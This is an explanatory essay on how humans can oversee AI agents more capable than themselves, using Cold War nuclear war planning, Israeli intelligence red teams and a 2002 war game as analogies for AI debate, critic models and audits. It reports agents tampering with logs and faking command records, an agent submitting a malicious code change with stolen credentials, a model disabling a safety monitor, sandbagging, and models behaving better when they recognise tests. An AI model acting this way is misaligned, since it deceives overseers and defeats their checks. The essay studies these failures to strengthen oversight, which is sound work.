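To test the transcripts, for example, METR's investigators traced 100 messages back to their authors. They needed to know how a biased sample misleads people and to have the standing to ask OpenAI for a better one, but they did not need to be better hackers than the agents. They could also learn facts from people that the agents didn't know. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool an automatic check of their transcripts, but METR's understanding was that OpenAI had never implemented it.

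People who work with several companies can notice when one company's monitoring is unusually weak, however capable its models are. They can also judge whether an agent's actions were acceptable. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent description. An AI system helping METR with the analysis failed to make clear that this was deceptive, but the human investigators thought it plainly was.

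The amount of material is a more serious obstacle for outside experts than a lack of skill. A transcript of a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, is about 750,000 words long and would take a person about 50 hours to read. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years, and many of METR's were several times as long. METR therefore had to leave most of the reading to AI systems. It could check only part of their work and expected that errors remained.

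A sufficiently capable agent might also hide its actions from everyone. METR found that agents testing ways to tamper with their logs had created false records of commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case it found was small and obvious, but better tampering might have left no trace. Team B had faced much the same problem with the submarine detector it could find no sign of. METR reasoned that if agents had succeeded in hiding their tampering, there would probably also be some attempts that were better than the crude tests but still detectable. It looked for these and found none. This gave the investigators a reason to trust the records that did not depend on outwitting the agents, though it did not prove that the records were sound, and METR did not claim that it did.

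## Setting rival experts against each other

When no outside expert can do an agent's work, a second agent might be able to. The overseer can't judge the second agent's work either, but two agents may reveal more than one if each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Each then has the knowledge to find a fault and a reason to report it, and the overseer only has to check the reported fault. Feaver similarly counted rival military services among the "fire alarms" that warn civilians of trouble.

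### The Navy's case against the nuclear war plan

By the late 1950s several American commands were planning their own nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, often on the same targets. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) uses declassified documents to trace the quarrel over how to combine the plans. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of the Air Force, wanted Strategic Air Command to write a single plan. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wanted the Joint Chiefs to control the planning. Burke put his case to President Dwight Eisenhower on 11 August 1960 and lost. A joint staff under General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command, would write the plan at that command's headquarters.

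Four days later Burke told Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, that he disagreed with the decision but would support it. According to Burke's own record, the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, he asked that the Joint Chiefs have all the data behind the plan "to prevent a snow job". Gates agreed.

The data mattered because Gates already expected the Navy to complain. Its admirals might well have criticised any plan the Air Force wrote, so a complaint alone was weak evidence of a flaw, much like Team B's verdict on the CIA. With access to the data, the admirals could make specific criticisms that others could check.

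Burke sent experienced officers to work on the planning staff, and the Navy soon had many criticisms. The planners understated what each weapon would do, because they counted only blast damage, ignored fire and radiation, and scored a weapon that missed its target as doing no damage. Burke pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". The planners also wanted near certainty that weapons would arrive. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that the chance of delivery averaged 85 per cent, when the Joint Chiefs had required only 75, and that radiation would have exceeded the Chiefs' limits.

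Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the plan in November. Power cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from the president that gave him about as much authority as the defence secretary. Kistiakowsky's criticisms closely matched the Navy's and the Army's, but carried more weight because he had no service to defend. Eisenhower later told an aide that the plan had frightened the devil out of him.

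Robert McNamara, who replaced Gates in January 1961, visited the planners within weeks. The Navy's representative thought he asked penetrating questions but had a weak grasp of weapons effects. McNamara asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed in 1945 with one 22-kiloton bomb. They said they would assign three weapons of 80 kilotons each.

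Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told McNamara that the plan needed so many weapons because it required a 90 per cent chance of severe damage. Lowering this to 70 per cent would halve the force, York said, and raising it to 99 per cent would double it. Simple probability gives nearly the same result if weapons succeed or fail independently. Raising the requirement from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number needed, and lowering it to 70 per cent reduces the number by 48 per cent, however likely one weapon is to destroy its target. McNamara could see, without understanding weapons, that a percentage buried in the planners' instructions largely determined the size of the force.

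General Shoup, the Marine commandant, raised the objection that was easiest for a civilian to understand. His service had the smallest nuclear role and so the least to gain. He reportedly asked Power whether the plan could spare China if China was not in the war. Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup then put his objection in writing.

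### What the rivalry cost

The services argued for a year about who should write the plan. Twining told Eisenhower that the Navy would sabotage a trial of the new system. Burke privately accused Air Force leaders of using "exactly the same techniques as the Communists" to win power in the Pentagon. He also complained to Gates that someone was starting a smear campaign against him in the newspapers. Gates replied that subordinates in every service kept fighting decisions that he and his predecessors had already made.

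The Navy's own interests also shaped its criticism. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that it favoured a small deterrent force aimed at a "finite" list of targets, which its new Polaris submarines could threaten. A shorter list would have given the Navy a larger share of the mission. Burke complained that the plan used too many weapons, but he also resisted Air Force efforts to exclude some of his carrier aircraft from it. An overseer can therefore rely on rivals to look for waste only in each other's forces.

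The Navy also learned some things too late to affect Gates's decision. He had apparently chosen Strategic Air Command's headquarters partly for its computers. More than two months later, in late October, Navy investigators concluded in an internal memo that the command used computers for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work.

Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved the plan in December 1960, and it took effect the following April. As Burr recounts, the criticism did not impress Power, but the Joint Chiefs gave him more detailed instructions for the next version. The August 1962 plan offered more options, including attacks meant to avoid cities, but still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. Rivalry had helped a president, two defence secretaries and the Joint Chiefs see what was wrong with the plan, but they changed much less of it than the critics wanted. Nearly thirty years later,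 Franklin Miller's group was still finding redundant warheads.

### How AI debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems by having them debate. The overseer asks a question, and two systems argue for different answers, taking turns to read and rebut each other's arguments. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, then reads the transcript and picks a winner. If training rewards each system for winning, each learns to look for errors in the other's case.

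The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps, which is too long for the judge to check. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If they agree on it, their disagreement arises in the second half, and otherwise it arises in the first. The judge then halves that part in the same way. After about ten rounds, a single step is left where they agree on the starting value but disagree on the result. The judge can then find out which system is wrong by checking that one step instead of all 1,000.

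This works because both systems can state exactly what they believe at every step. But a dishonest debater may build a long argument out of claims that each sound reasonable, with the flaw hidden somewhere among them. An honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the flaw. If one claim in 1,000 is false, a judge who picks a claim at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking the false one. Theorists call these obfuscated arguments, and in 2025 they were still working out when debate can work despite them.

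Some positions are also easier to argue for than others, whether or not they are true, and AI systems can already out-argue champion debaters. Two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Training can discourage this by making one side's gain the other's loss, but neither side will expose a false claim that both believe.

Debate also works better for settling facts than for deciding what matters. Two AI systems could expose errors in each other's estimates of how many people an attack would kill, but checking a single step could not settle whether the United States should have planned to attack China in a war with the Soviet Union.

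### Critic models

A critic model looks for faults in another model's work, and the overseer checks the faults it reports. Unlike debate, this doesn't require two competing answers, so it suits computer code or a long plan. It relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer who missed that a program ignores refunds can confirm the fault in a minute by entering a refund.

If training rewards a critic for every fault it reports, the critic may learn to invent some. Even an honest critic can raise many false alarms when few of the agent's acts are bad. Suppose 1 per cent of the acts are bad, and the critic flags 90 per cent of the bad acts and 10 per cent of the good ones. Then only about one flagged act in twelve is bad. An overseer who stops every flagged act will block many good ones, while one who has seen eleven false alarms may approve the bad act. The overseer therefore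 needs to be able to check the alarms, and the critic should have to say exactly where the fault is and how to reproduce it.

### Early experiments on debate

Researchers first compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer to a judge. They usually assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate because stronger consultants were also more persuasive when arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the judge also hears a rebuttal from an equally able opponent.

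Debate compares less favorably with consultancy when the consultant can choose which answer to defend. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with weak AI models as judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that it was hard to reliably outperform such a consultant in both that study and their own. If the agent is usually right, simply believing it is a strong alternative to supervising it.

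### Scaling laws for oversight

These experiments did not show how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the two sides grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI models of different abilities play games against each other. One side, the Guard, tried to catch or stop the other, the Houdini.

They rated the players with the Elo system, which chess uses to predict results. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

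$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9 per cent of games, or one for every ten it loses. Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability need not produce a 400-point gap in a particular game, because the game may favour one side or extra ability may stop helping. In a simple counting game, for example, models could not improve once they had found the perfect strategy.

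Engels and colleagues then used the results to estimate how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In this scheme, a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Direct oversight of the strongest system then succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds about 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. Adding a second model makes each step easier but lowers the overall success rate to 56 per cent, because all three steps must succeed. Without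 the overseer's advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent, so nesting can't make up for a game that gives the overseer no advantage.

The table shows what happened in each game and the estimated success of nested oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of steps.

| Game | The Guard's task | How skill changed as models became more able | Estimated success |
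|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret killer through discussion | Both sides improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Both sides improved, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improved, escapers mostly did not | 9.4% |

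Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time, while a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. The estimate for debate therefore amounts to hardly any useful oversight at that gap, even though more capable judges did better. The rates for the other games are low for a safeguard that might have to work at the first attempt, and Engels and colleagues found that they fell further as the gap widened.

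Backdoor Code tests critics as well as saboteurs. More able saboteurs won more often, mainly because more of their sabotage worked, whereas many attempts by weaker models broke the program. Among the hidden faults that worked, those from more able saboteurs were no more likely to escape notice. This is mildly reassuring, but the faults were often obvious to people, and real sabotage can spread across many files.

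The exact percentages deserve little confidence. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the observed range. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed. The researchers told the models to deceive, and deception a model learned on its own might look different. The nested estimates also treat each step as independent, although a mistake at one step could make another at the next step more likely.

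Another weakness of Wargames is that a separate AI model narrated the story and decided whether the escape had succeeded. In 12 per cent of the transcripts, that model introduced the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website. That model's tendencies may have influenced the results as much as the players' skill. Still, the games show that the same gap in ability can be much more dangerous on one task than on another, so an overseer should measure performance on the task at hand instead of relying on a model's general rating.

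### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer catches more faults only by finding some that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a given fault 4 per cent of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, that figure is 20 per cent, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Two AI models from the same company may be much closer to the second case, because people with similar blind spots probably trained them on similar data with similar methods. Models from different companies also share much of their training data. Asking one model several times helps only with its random errors. In Backdoor Code, the Guard judged each program five times and took the majority view. If five independent judges each missed 20 per cent of faults, their majority would miss only about 6 per cent, but a model that doesn't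 understand a kind of fault will probably miss it all five times.

The difference can decide whether review is worthwhile. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of the agent's acts are bad and each does 5,000 units of harm, while a good act is worth 10 units and each review uses 1 unit. Each reviewer wrongly stops 10 per cent of good acts, and either can stop an act alone.

| Reviewers | Bad acts missed | Good acts stopped | Average value of an act |
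|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 10% | −2.1 |
| Two, with independent errors | 4% | 19% | 4.0 |
| Two, halfway between | 12% | 14.5% | 0.5 |
| Two, with identical errors | 20% | 10% | −3.1 |

An agent that isn't worth using with one reviewer becomes worth using with a second if the reviewers' errors are independent. If both reviewers make the same errors, the second only adds work.

Adding reviewers doesn't help with faults that all of them miss. If 15 per cent of faults are invisible to every model trained in a certain way, a hundred such models will still miss that 15 per cent. An overseer can estimate how much reviewers' blind spots overlap by planting faults and recording which ones each reviewer misses. A second reviewer is useful for catching what the first misses, so a mediocre one with unusual strengths may be a better addition than an excellent one that resembles the first.

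Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to combine reviewers who look for different things. Each overseer scores every act the agent proposes and also a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The method adds up how far each overseer's score for an act differs from that overseer's score for the alternative. If *U* is the agent's own rating of the act and Δ is this total, the method picks the act with the highest value of

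$$U-\lambda\Delta$$

The number *λ* sets how cautious the system is. Suppose an agent can rewrite a program (*U* = 10, Δ = 8), make a small repair (*U* = 6, Δ = 2) or do nothing (0 for both). The method picks the rewrite when *λ* is 0.5, the small repair when *λ* is 1, and doing nothing when *λ* is 4. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, and an act that worries several of them gets a larger penalty.

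The method also adjusts *λ* as it runs, raising it after a harmful act to increase caution and lowering it slightly after a harmless one. If the overseer will accept harm in 5 per cent of acts, one harmful act raises *λ* by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm then settles at or below the target, even if circumstances change unpredictably. In their experiments, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent, and the rate of harm came close to the target.

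The guarantee requires someone to find out whether each act did harm. An overseer who knows much less than the agent may not find out, and a fault that nobody notices makes the system less cautious. A guarantee about the long-run average is also little help when a single failure could be catastrophic. The method is most useful for frequent, recoverable errors that someone eventually discovers.

### Judges who already trust the agent

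In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the agent would have chosen. A real overseer usually does, and may also know that the agent is right most of the time. People in this position tend to notice evidence for the agent's answer and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of them. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half read its arguments for both possible answers before talking with it freely, while the other half only had the conversation. Reading both cases made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Because the model was usually right, a method that helps people reject its errors has to avoid also leading them to reject its correct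 answers.

In another study, participants read the model's long answers and checked them online. The model also gave one group guidance on how to do this research. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, so the research did not work as an independent check. Someone who already half believes an answer may search using its terms, find pages that share its assumptions and stop there.

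An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people's own knowledge probably explained part of the improvement. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly.

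A person and a model can together outscore either one alone without anyone judging the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 65 per cent. The model scores 75 per cent and is equally accurate whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the model otherwise, the team scores 82.5 per cent. If the model improves to 95 per cent, the team scores 96.5 per cent, so the person adds only 1.5 points. Once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, copying it throughout gives the same score.

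An experiment on oversight should therefore compare the overseer with someone who always agrees with the agent, and report separately how well the overseer does when the agent is wrong. In practice, an overseer could read the case for each option before learning which one the agent prefers. This would have been harder in 1960, because everyone in the Pentagon knew which option each service preferred.

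### AI overseers that nobody has verified

AI companies already use AI systems to check other AI systems, including in safety tests. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that the alignment of these AI overseers "is itself unverified" and that debate and similar methods might not work for superhuman systems. The Consensus records expert opinion and does not test either claim, but its point about AI overseers is hard to dismiss, because an overseer who can't tell whether one agent has a goal gap doesn't solve the problem by adding a second agent whose goals are just as uncertain.

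A weaker model may be a safer reviewer because people understand it better, but it is also more likely to miss a fault. A stronger model may find the fault but have its own reason not to report it. Bengio and colleagues call for research on combining people with relatively trusted weaker systems, and on AI systems that only estimate whether an act is dangerous and don't pursue goals of their own. Planted faults can show whether a reviewer can find problems, but not whether it will report a real one it would prefer to hide. Gates knew what Burke wanted for the Navy and could allow for it when Burke criticised the plan, but an overseer who doesn't know what an AI reviewer wants can't make the same allowance.

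## Setting up a red team

A red team criticises a plan because the overseer has told it to, whereas rival services criticise each other to protect their own interests. Unlike an outside expert, who is free to report that the plan is sound, red team members have to find what is wrong with it, or play the enemy, whatever they privately think. Because objecting is their job, red team members can more easily attack a popular plan without seeming disloyal.

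A red team would object even to a good plan, so its verdict alone is weak evidence, as Team B's was. The team has to find a specific flaw that other people can check.

### Members, access and replies

Red-team members need to know the work well enough to attack it, and they need enough rank or reputation for senior people to read what they write. An officer whose next promotion depends on the planners has a reason to go easy on them, so someone other than the planners should decide red-team members' next assignments.

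A red team's task determines what it should see. A team looking for flaws should see everything the planners saw, including the raw evidence, but a team playing the enemy should see only what a real enemy could find out.

The team should report to someone above the planners, so that the planners can't suppress its findings. The planners should also have to answer its most serious criticisms in writing, because if they only have to listen, they can carry on as before. A written answer commits them to saying which evidence they rely on and what would change their minds, and the overseer can later compare it with events. Answering takes the planners' time, so the team should be limited to its few best objections.

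### Israel's devil's advocates

Egyptian forces surprised Israel on Yom Kippur in October 1973, after Israeli military intelligence had misread President Anwar Sadat's intentions. On the advice of a commission of inquiry, military intelligence created a unit in 1974 to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. According to the magazine Al Majalla, the unit's nickname is Ifha Mistabra, an Aramaic saying that means "the opposite turned out to be true".

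In September 2023 the prevailing Israeli view was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want a major war. The head of the unit disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 that he warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and government. The prevailing view did not change, and on 7 October Hamas led an attack that killed at least 1,195 people.

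The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* also describes two written assessments from that September, though the two outlets may share a source. A warning that Hamas could soon start a confrontation is much less specific than a forecast of a mass invasion. According to The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*, the army's chief of staff later appointed independent experts to examine its failure to act on intelligence.

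By 2023 the unit had little standing. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the army had reduced the number of officers in the unit and the rank of its commander, and that the unit had lost its relevance. The Cipher Brief reports that it had only a handful of staff. After 1973 Israel also gave its other intelligence agencies their own analysts so that leaders would hear more than one view, but Bar thinks the agencies drifted back into consensus over the years.

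Low rank is probably not the whole explanation. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email that a sergeant in Israeli signals intelligence sent to senior officers shortly before the attack. In it, the sergeant warned that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." Nobody had assigned the sergeant to dissent, so officers could not dismiss the warning on those grounds. They rejected it anyway, which suggests the shared belief about Hamas was the larger obstacle.

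Sensible leaders may also have good reason to doubt most warnings. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 200, and a devil's advocate gives a warning before 80 per cent of attacks but also in 10 per cent of quiet months. A warning then raises the chance of an attack that month from 0.5 per cent to about 4 per cent. A leader who disbelieves every warning will nearly always be right. But a precaution is still worthwhile if it costs less than 4 per cent of the harm it would prevent, and keeping extra troops near a border for a few weeks might easily pass that test. An overseer should therefore treat whether a red team's warning is probably true and how to respond to it as separate questions.

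### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the American military's Joint Forces Command ran a war game called Millennium Challenge to test a new concept, "rapid decisive operations". The game cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). In the scenario, set in 2007, American forces ("Blue") faced a fictional enemy in the Gulf ("Red"). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. He later called the exercise "rigged", and the Pentagon released his report on it, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), after an eleven-year wait.

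Van Riper could see about as much as a real enemy commander. Filters removed Blue's true positions from his computers, and he followed events through simulated news broadcasts and briefings on his own units. He sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields signalled to aircraft with lights. The controllers had assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. An enemy who behaved as they expected would never have exposed this assumption, and they gave it up only after detailed briefings on what Red was doing.

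Blue sent Red an ultimatum, and Van Riper struck first with aircraft, ships and missiles. OODA Loop, summarising a press report, says he targeted a fleet of 16 warships and amphibious vessels. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper's report, they based this figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise".

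The simulation did favour Red through a fault that stopped one of Blue's missile types from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

The controllers restored most of the fleet and tightened the rules. For a time, only Blue was allowed to start a fight at night. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's staff. Blue could not gather enough force to capture four islands, so the controllers had Red surrender two. When Blue could not find Red's commander, they gave Blue his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

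The organisers had reasons for this. Joint Forces Command saw the event as an experiment, and *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a critical commentary, accepts that testing equipment and concepts often requires scripting and that such a large event could not have been entirely free play. The controllers told Van Riper that they lacked the staff to play around the clock, and that the simulation had to match exercises by real troops on a fixed schedule. If the fleet had stayed sunk, many of those troops would have had nothing to practise.

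This is a good defence of restarting the game, but not of treating what followed as evidence for the concept. Van Riper was judging a contest he had taken part in, yet he did not claim that every restriction mattered. He thought the biased news broadcasts, for example, had only a minor effect. His main complaint was that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think and adapt. Joint Forces Command later conceded in its post-mortem that scripting had ensured Blue's victory. According to *Six Rules for Wargaming*, a War on the Rocks article co-written by a member of the red team, the command's credibility never recovered.

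An overseer can keep a war game's test of the plan separate from the troops' rehearsal. Before the game starts, someone other than the planners should write down which results would count against the plan. If Red, the opposing team, sinks the fleet, that result goes to the overseer before the ships are restored so the troops can continue rehearsing.

### Searching AI models for planted flaws

Nobody knew in advance what was wrong with Blue's concept, so the two sides could argue about what the game had shown. Researchers testing an AI model can avoid that argument by planting a flaw themselves and asking others to find it.

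In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that could examine the model's internal parameters and samples of its training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the training data. Access determined the outcome, as it had in Franklin Miller's review of the nuclear plan.

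The exercise could not show how often auditors raise false alarms, because every team had a flawed model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their red team produced five models. Two deliberately did worse on some tests than they could have, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two flawed ones. After a further phase in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable success rate.

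Taylor and colleagues also found that training a flawed model on a single correct answer to a test restored its full performance on that test. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement was weak evidence that a model was flawed. But an overseer who only wants to know what a model can do may be able to remove the flaw without first proving it exists.

Auditors do better when the model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's model Claude to sabotage the company's work. One of them, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, disabled the monitor's detection of misbehaviour instead. An automated auditor tested these models and two harmless ones. A researcher then had two hours to tell them apart, and he classified all five correctly.

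The automated auditor's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had correctly described sabotage by the other two, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An overseer who reads only an AI reviewer's final report could therefore miss something the reviewer had already recorded.

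With more models, researchers can compare the success rates of different tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right 35.5 per cent of the time when the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations, and 58 per cent with the best extra tool.

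The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded on up to 86.6 per cent of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned it from examples. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but this is weak evidence of how well it would find flaws that arise in other ways. The AuditBench investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better.

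### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in an audit than in real use, especially if it can tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as the more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from each of the main companies did best. The study measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

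Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more once researchers removed their awareness of the test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that a model can look safer partly because it knows someone is testing it. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites other research that found small effects at most, so the size of the problem is uncertain and probably differs between models.

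If a model behaves well in each of 300 tests, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 per cent of the time. But if the model recognised 90 per cent of them as tests and would always behave well in those, only 30 were informative. The model could then misbehave up to about 10 per cent of the time in real use. The overseer can't correct for this without knowing how many tests the model recognised.

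Companies usually estimate that number by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This count can mislead, as shown by a UK AI Security Institute finding that Donnelly and colleagues report. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent, but spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent. An overseer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. Anthropic said in its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized".

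Researchers have tried to use a model's internal activity to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

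*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator thought its own tests were unreliable. This was more useful to an overseer than a favourable verdict based on those tests would have been.

### Testing the overseer with planted faults

A red team can also test the overseer. Someone plants known faults in work that is waiting for review, mixes it with sound work and counts how many faults the reviewers catch. Without the sound work, reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The person who plants the faults must also keep a list of them, so that nobody puts a missed one into use.

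Suppose the reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted faults, a catch rate of 40 per cent. A small sample leaves a wide range of plausible true rates. If *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of faults and *z* is 1.96, a standard 95 per cent interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If an overseer catches 8 out of 20 bad acts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. Even the top of this range would be too low in the earlier break-even example, where an overseer who wrongly stopped 30 per cent of good acts had to catch about three-quarters of the bad ones.

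| Faults caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 160 of 400 | 40% | 35% to 45% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

Even after a perfect score on 20 faults, the true miss rate could be up to 16 per cent, which is far too high if one miss could be catastrophic.

The catch rate also helps an overseer estimate how many real faults remain. If the reviewers found 12 real faults while catching 40 per cent of the planted ones, the work probably contained about 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 real faults, of which 18 are still there. If the true catch rate is at one end of the interval rather than 40 per cent, the total could be as low as about 20 or as high as about 55.

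*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this test for companies that use AI to do AI research. In "oversight red-teaming", a company instructs an AI system to subvert research in a closed copy of its working environment, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and records the percentage of these acts that its oversight catches. The test measures whether the company would notice sabotage, but not whether its AI systems would attempt any without instructions. Chan and colleagues also warn that the system may behave differently in a closed environment because it is less realistic.

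In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object that the proposal mainly tests automated monitoring, not whether the people in charge understand the work. They propose that independent auditors question staff about work the staff have accepted from AI systems, and that the staff answer without using AI. If nobody responsible could explain an important piece of work, its development would stop until someone could.

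### Why an abler agent's faults may be harder to find

A red team can plant only the faults it can think of. If the agent knows more than everyone in the organisation, some of its mistakes will involve things nobody there understands well enough to imitate. The errors left in a capable agent's work also tend to be subtle ones that it could not see or chose not to remove. A planted fault may look out of place in someone else's work, just as some of the AuditBench models were easier to expose because of how they had learned their behaviour. Reviewers who know a test is under way may also read more carefully than usual.

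Suppose half of an agent's real faults resemble the planted ones, and reviewers catch 40 per cent of that half but only 5 per cent of the other. They would then catch 22.5 per cent of real faults overall. Since they found 12, the estimated total would be about 53 instead of 30, and more than 40 would still be in the work.

An overseer can make the test harder by planting copies of real faults that earlier reviewers missed, or by asking another capable AI system to design some. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording the defects found after review. If reviewers caught 40 per cent of the planted faults but missed nearly all the real ones found later, the planted faults were too easy. This comparison leaves out faults nobody has found yet, so it is safer to treat the catch rate for planted faults as an upper limit on the rate for real ones.

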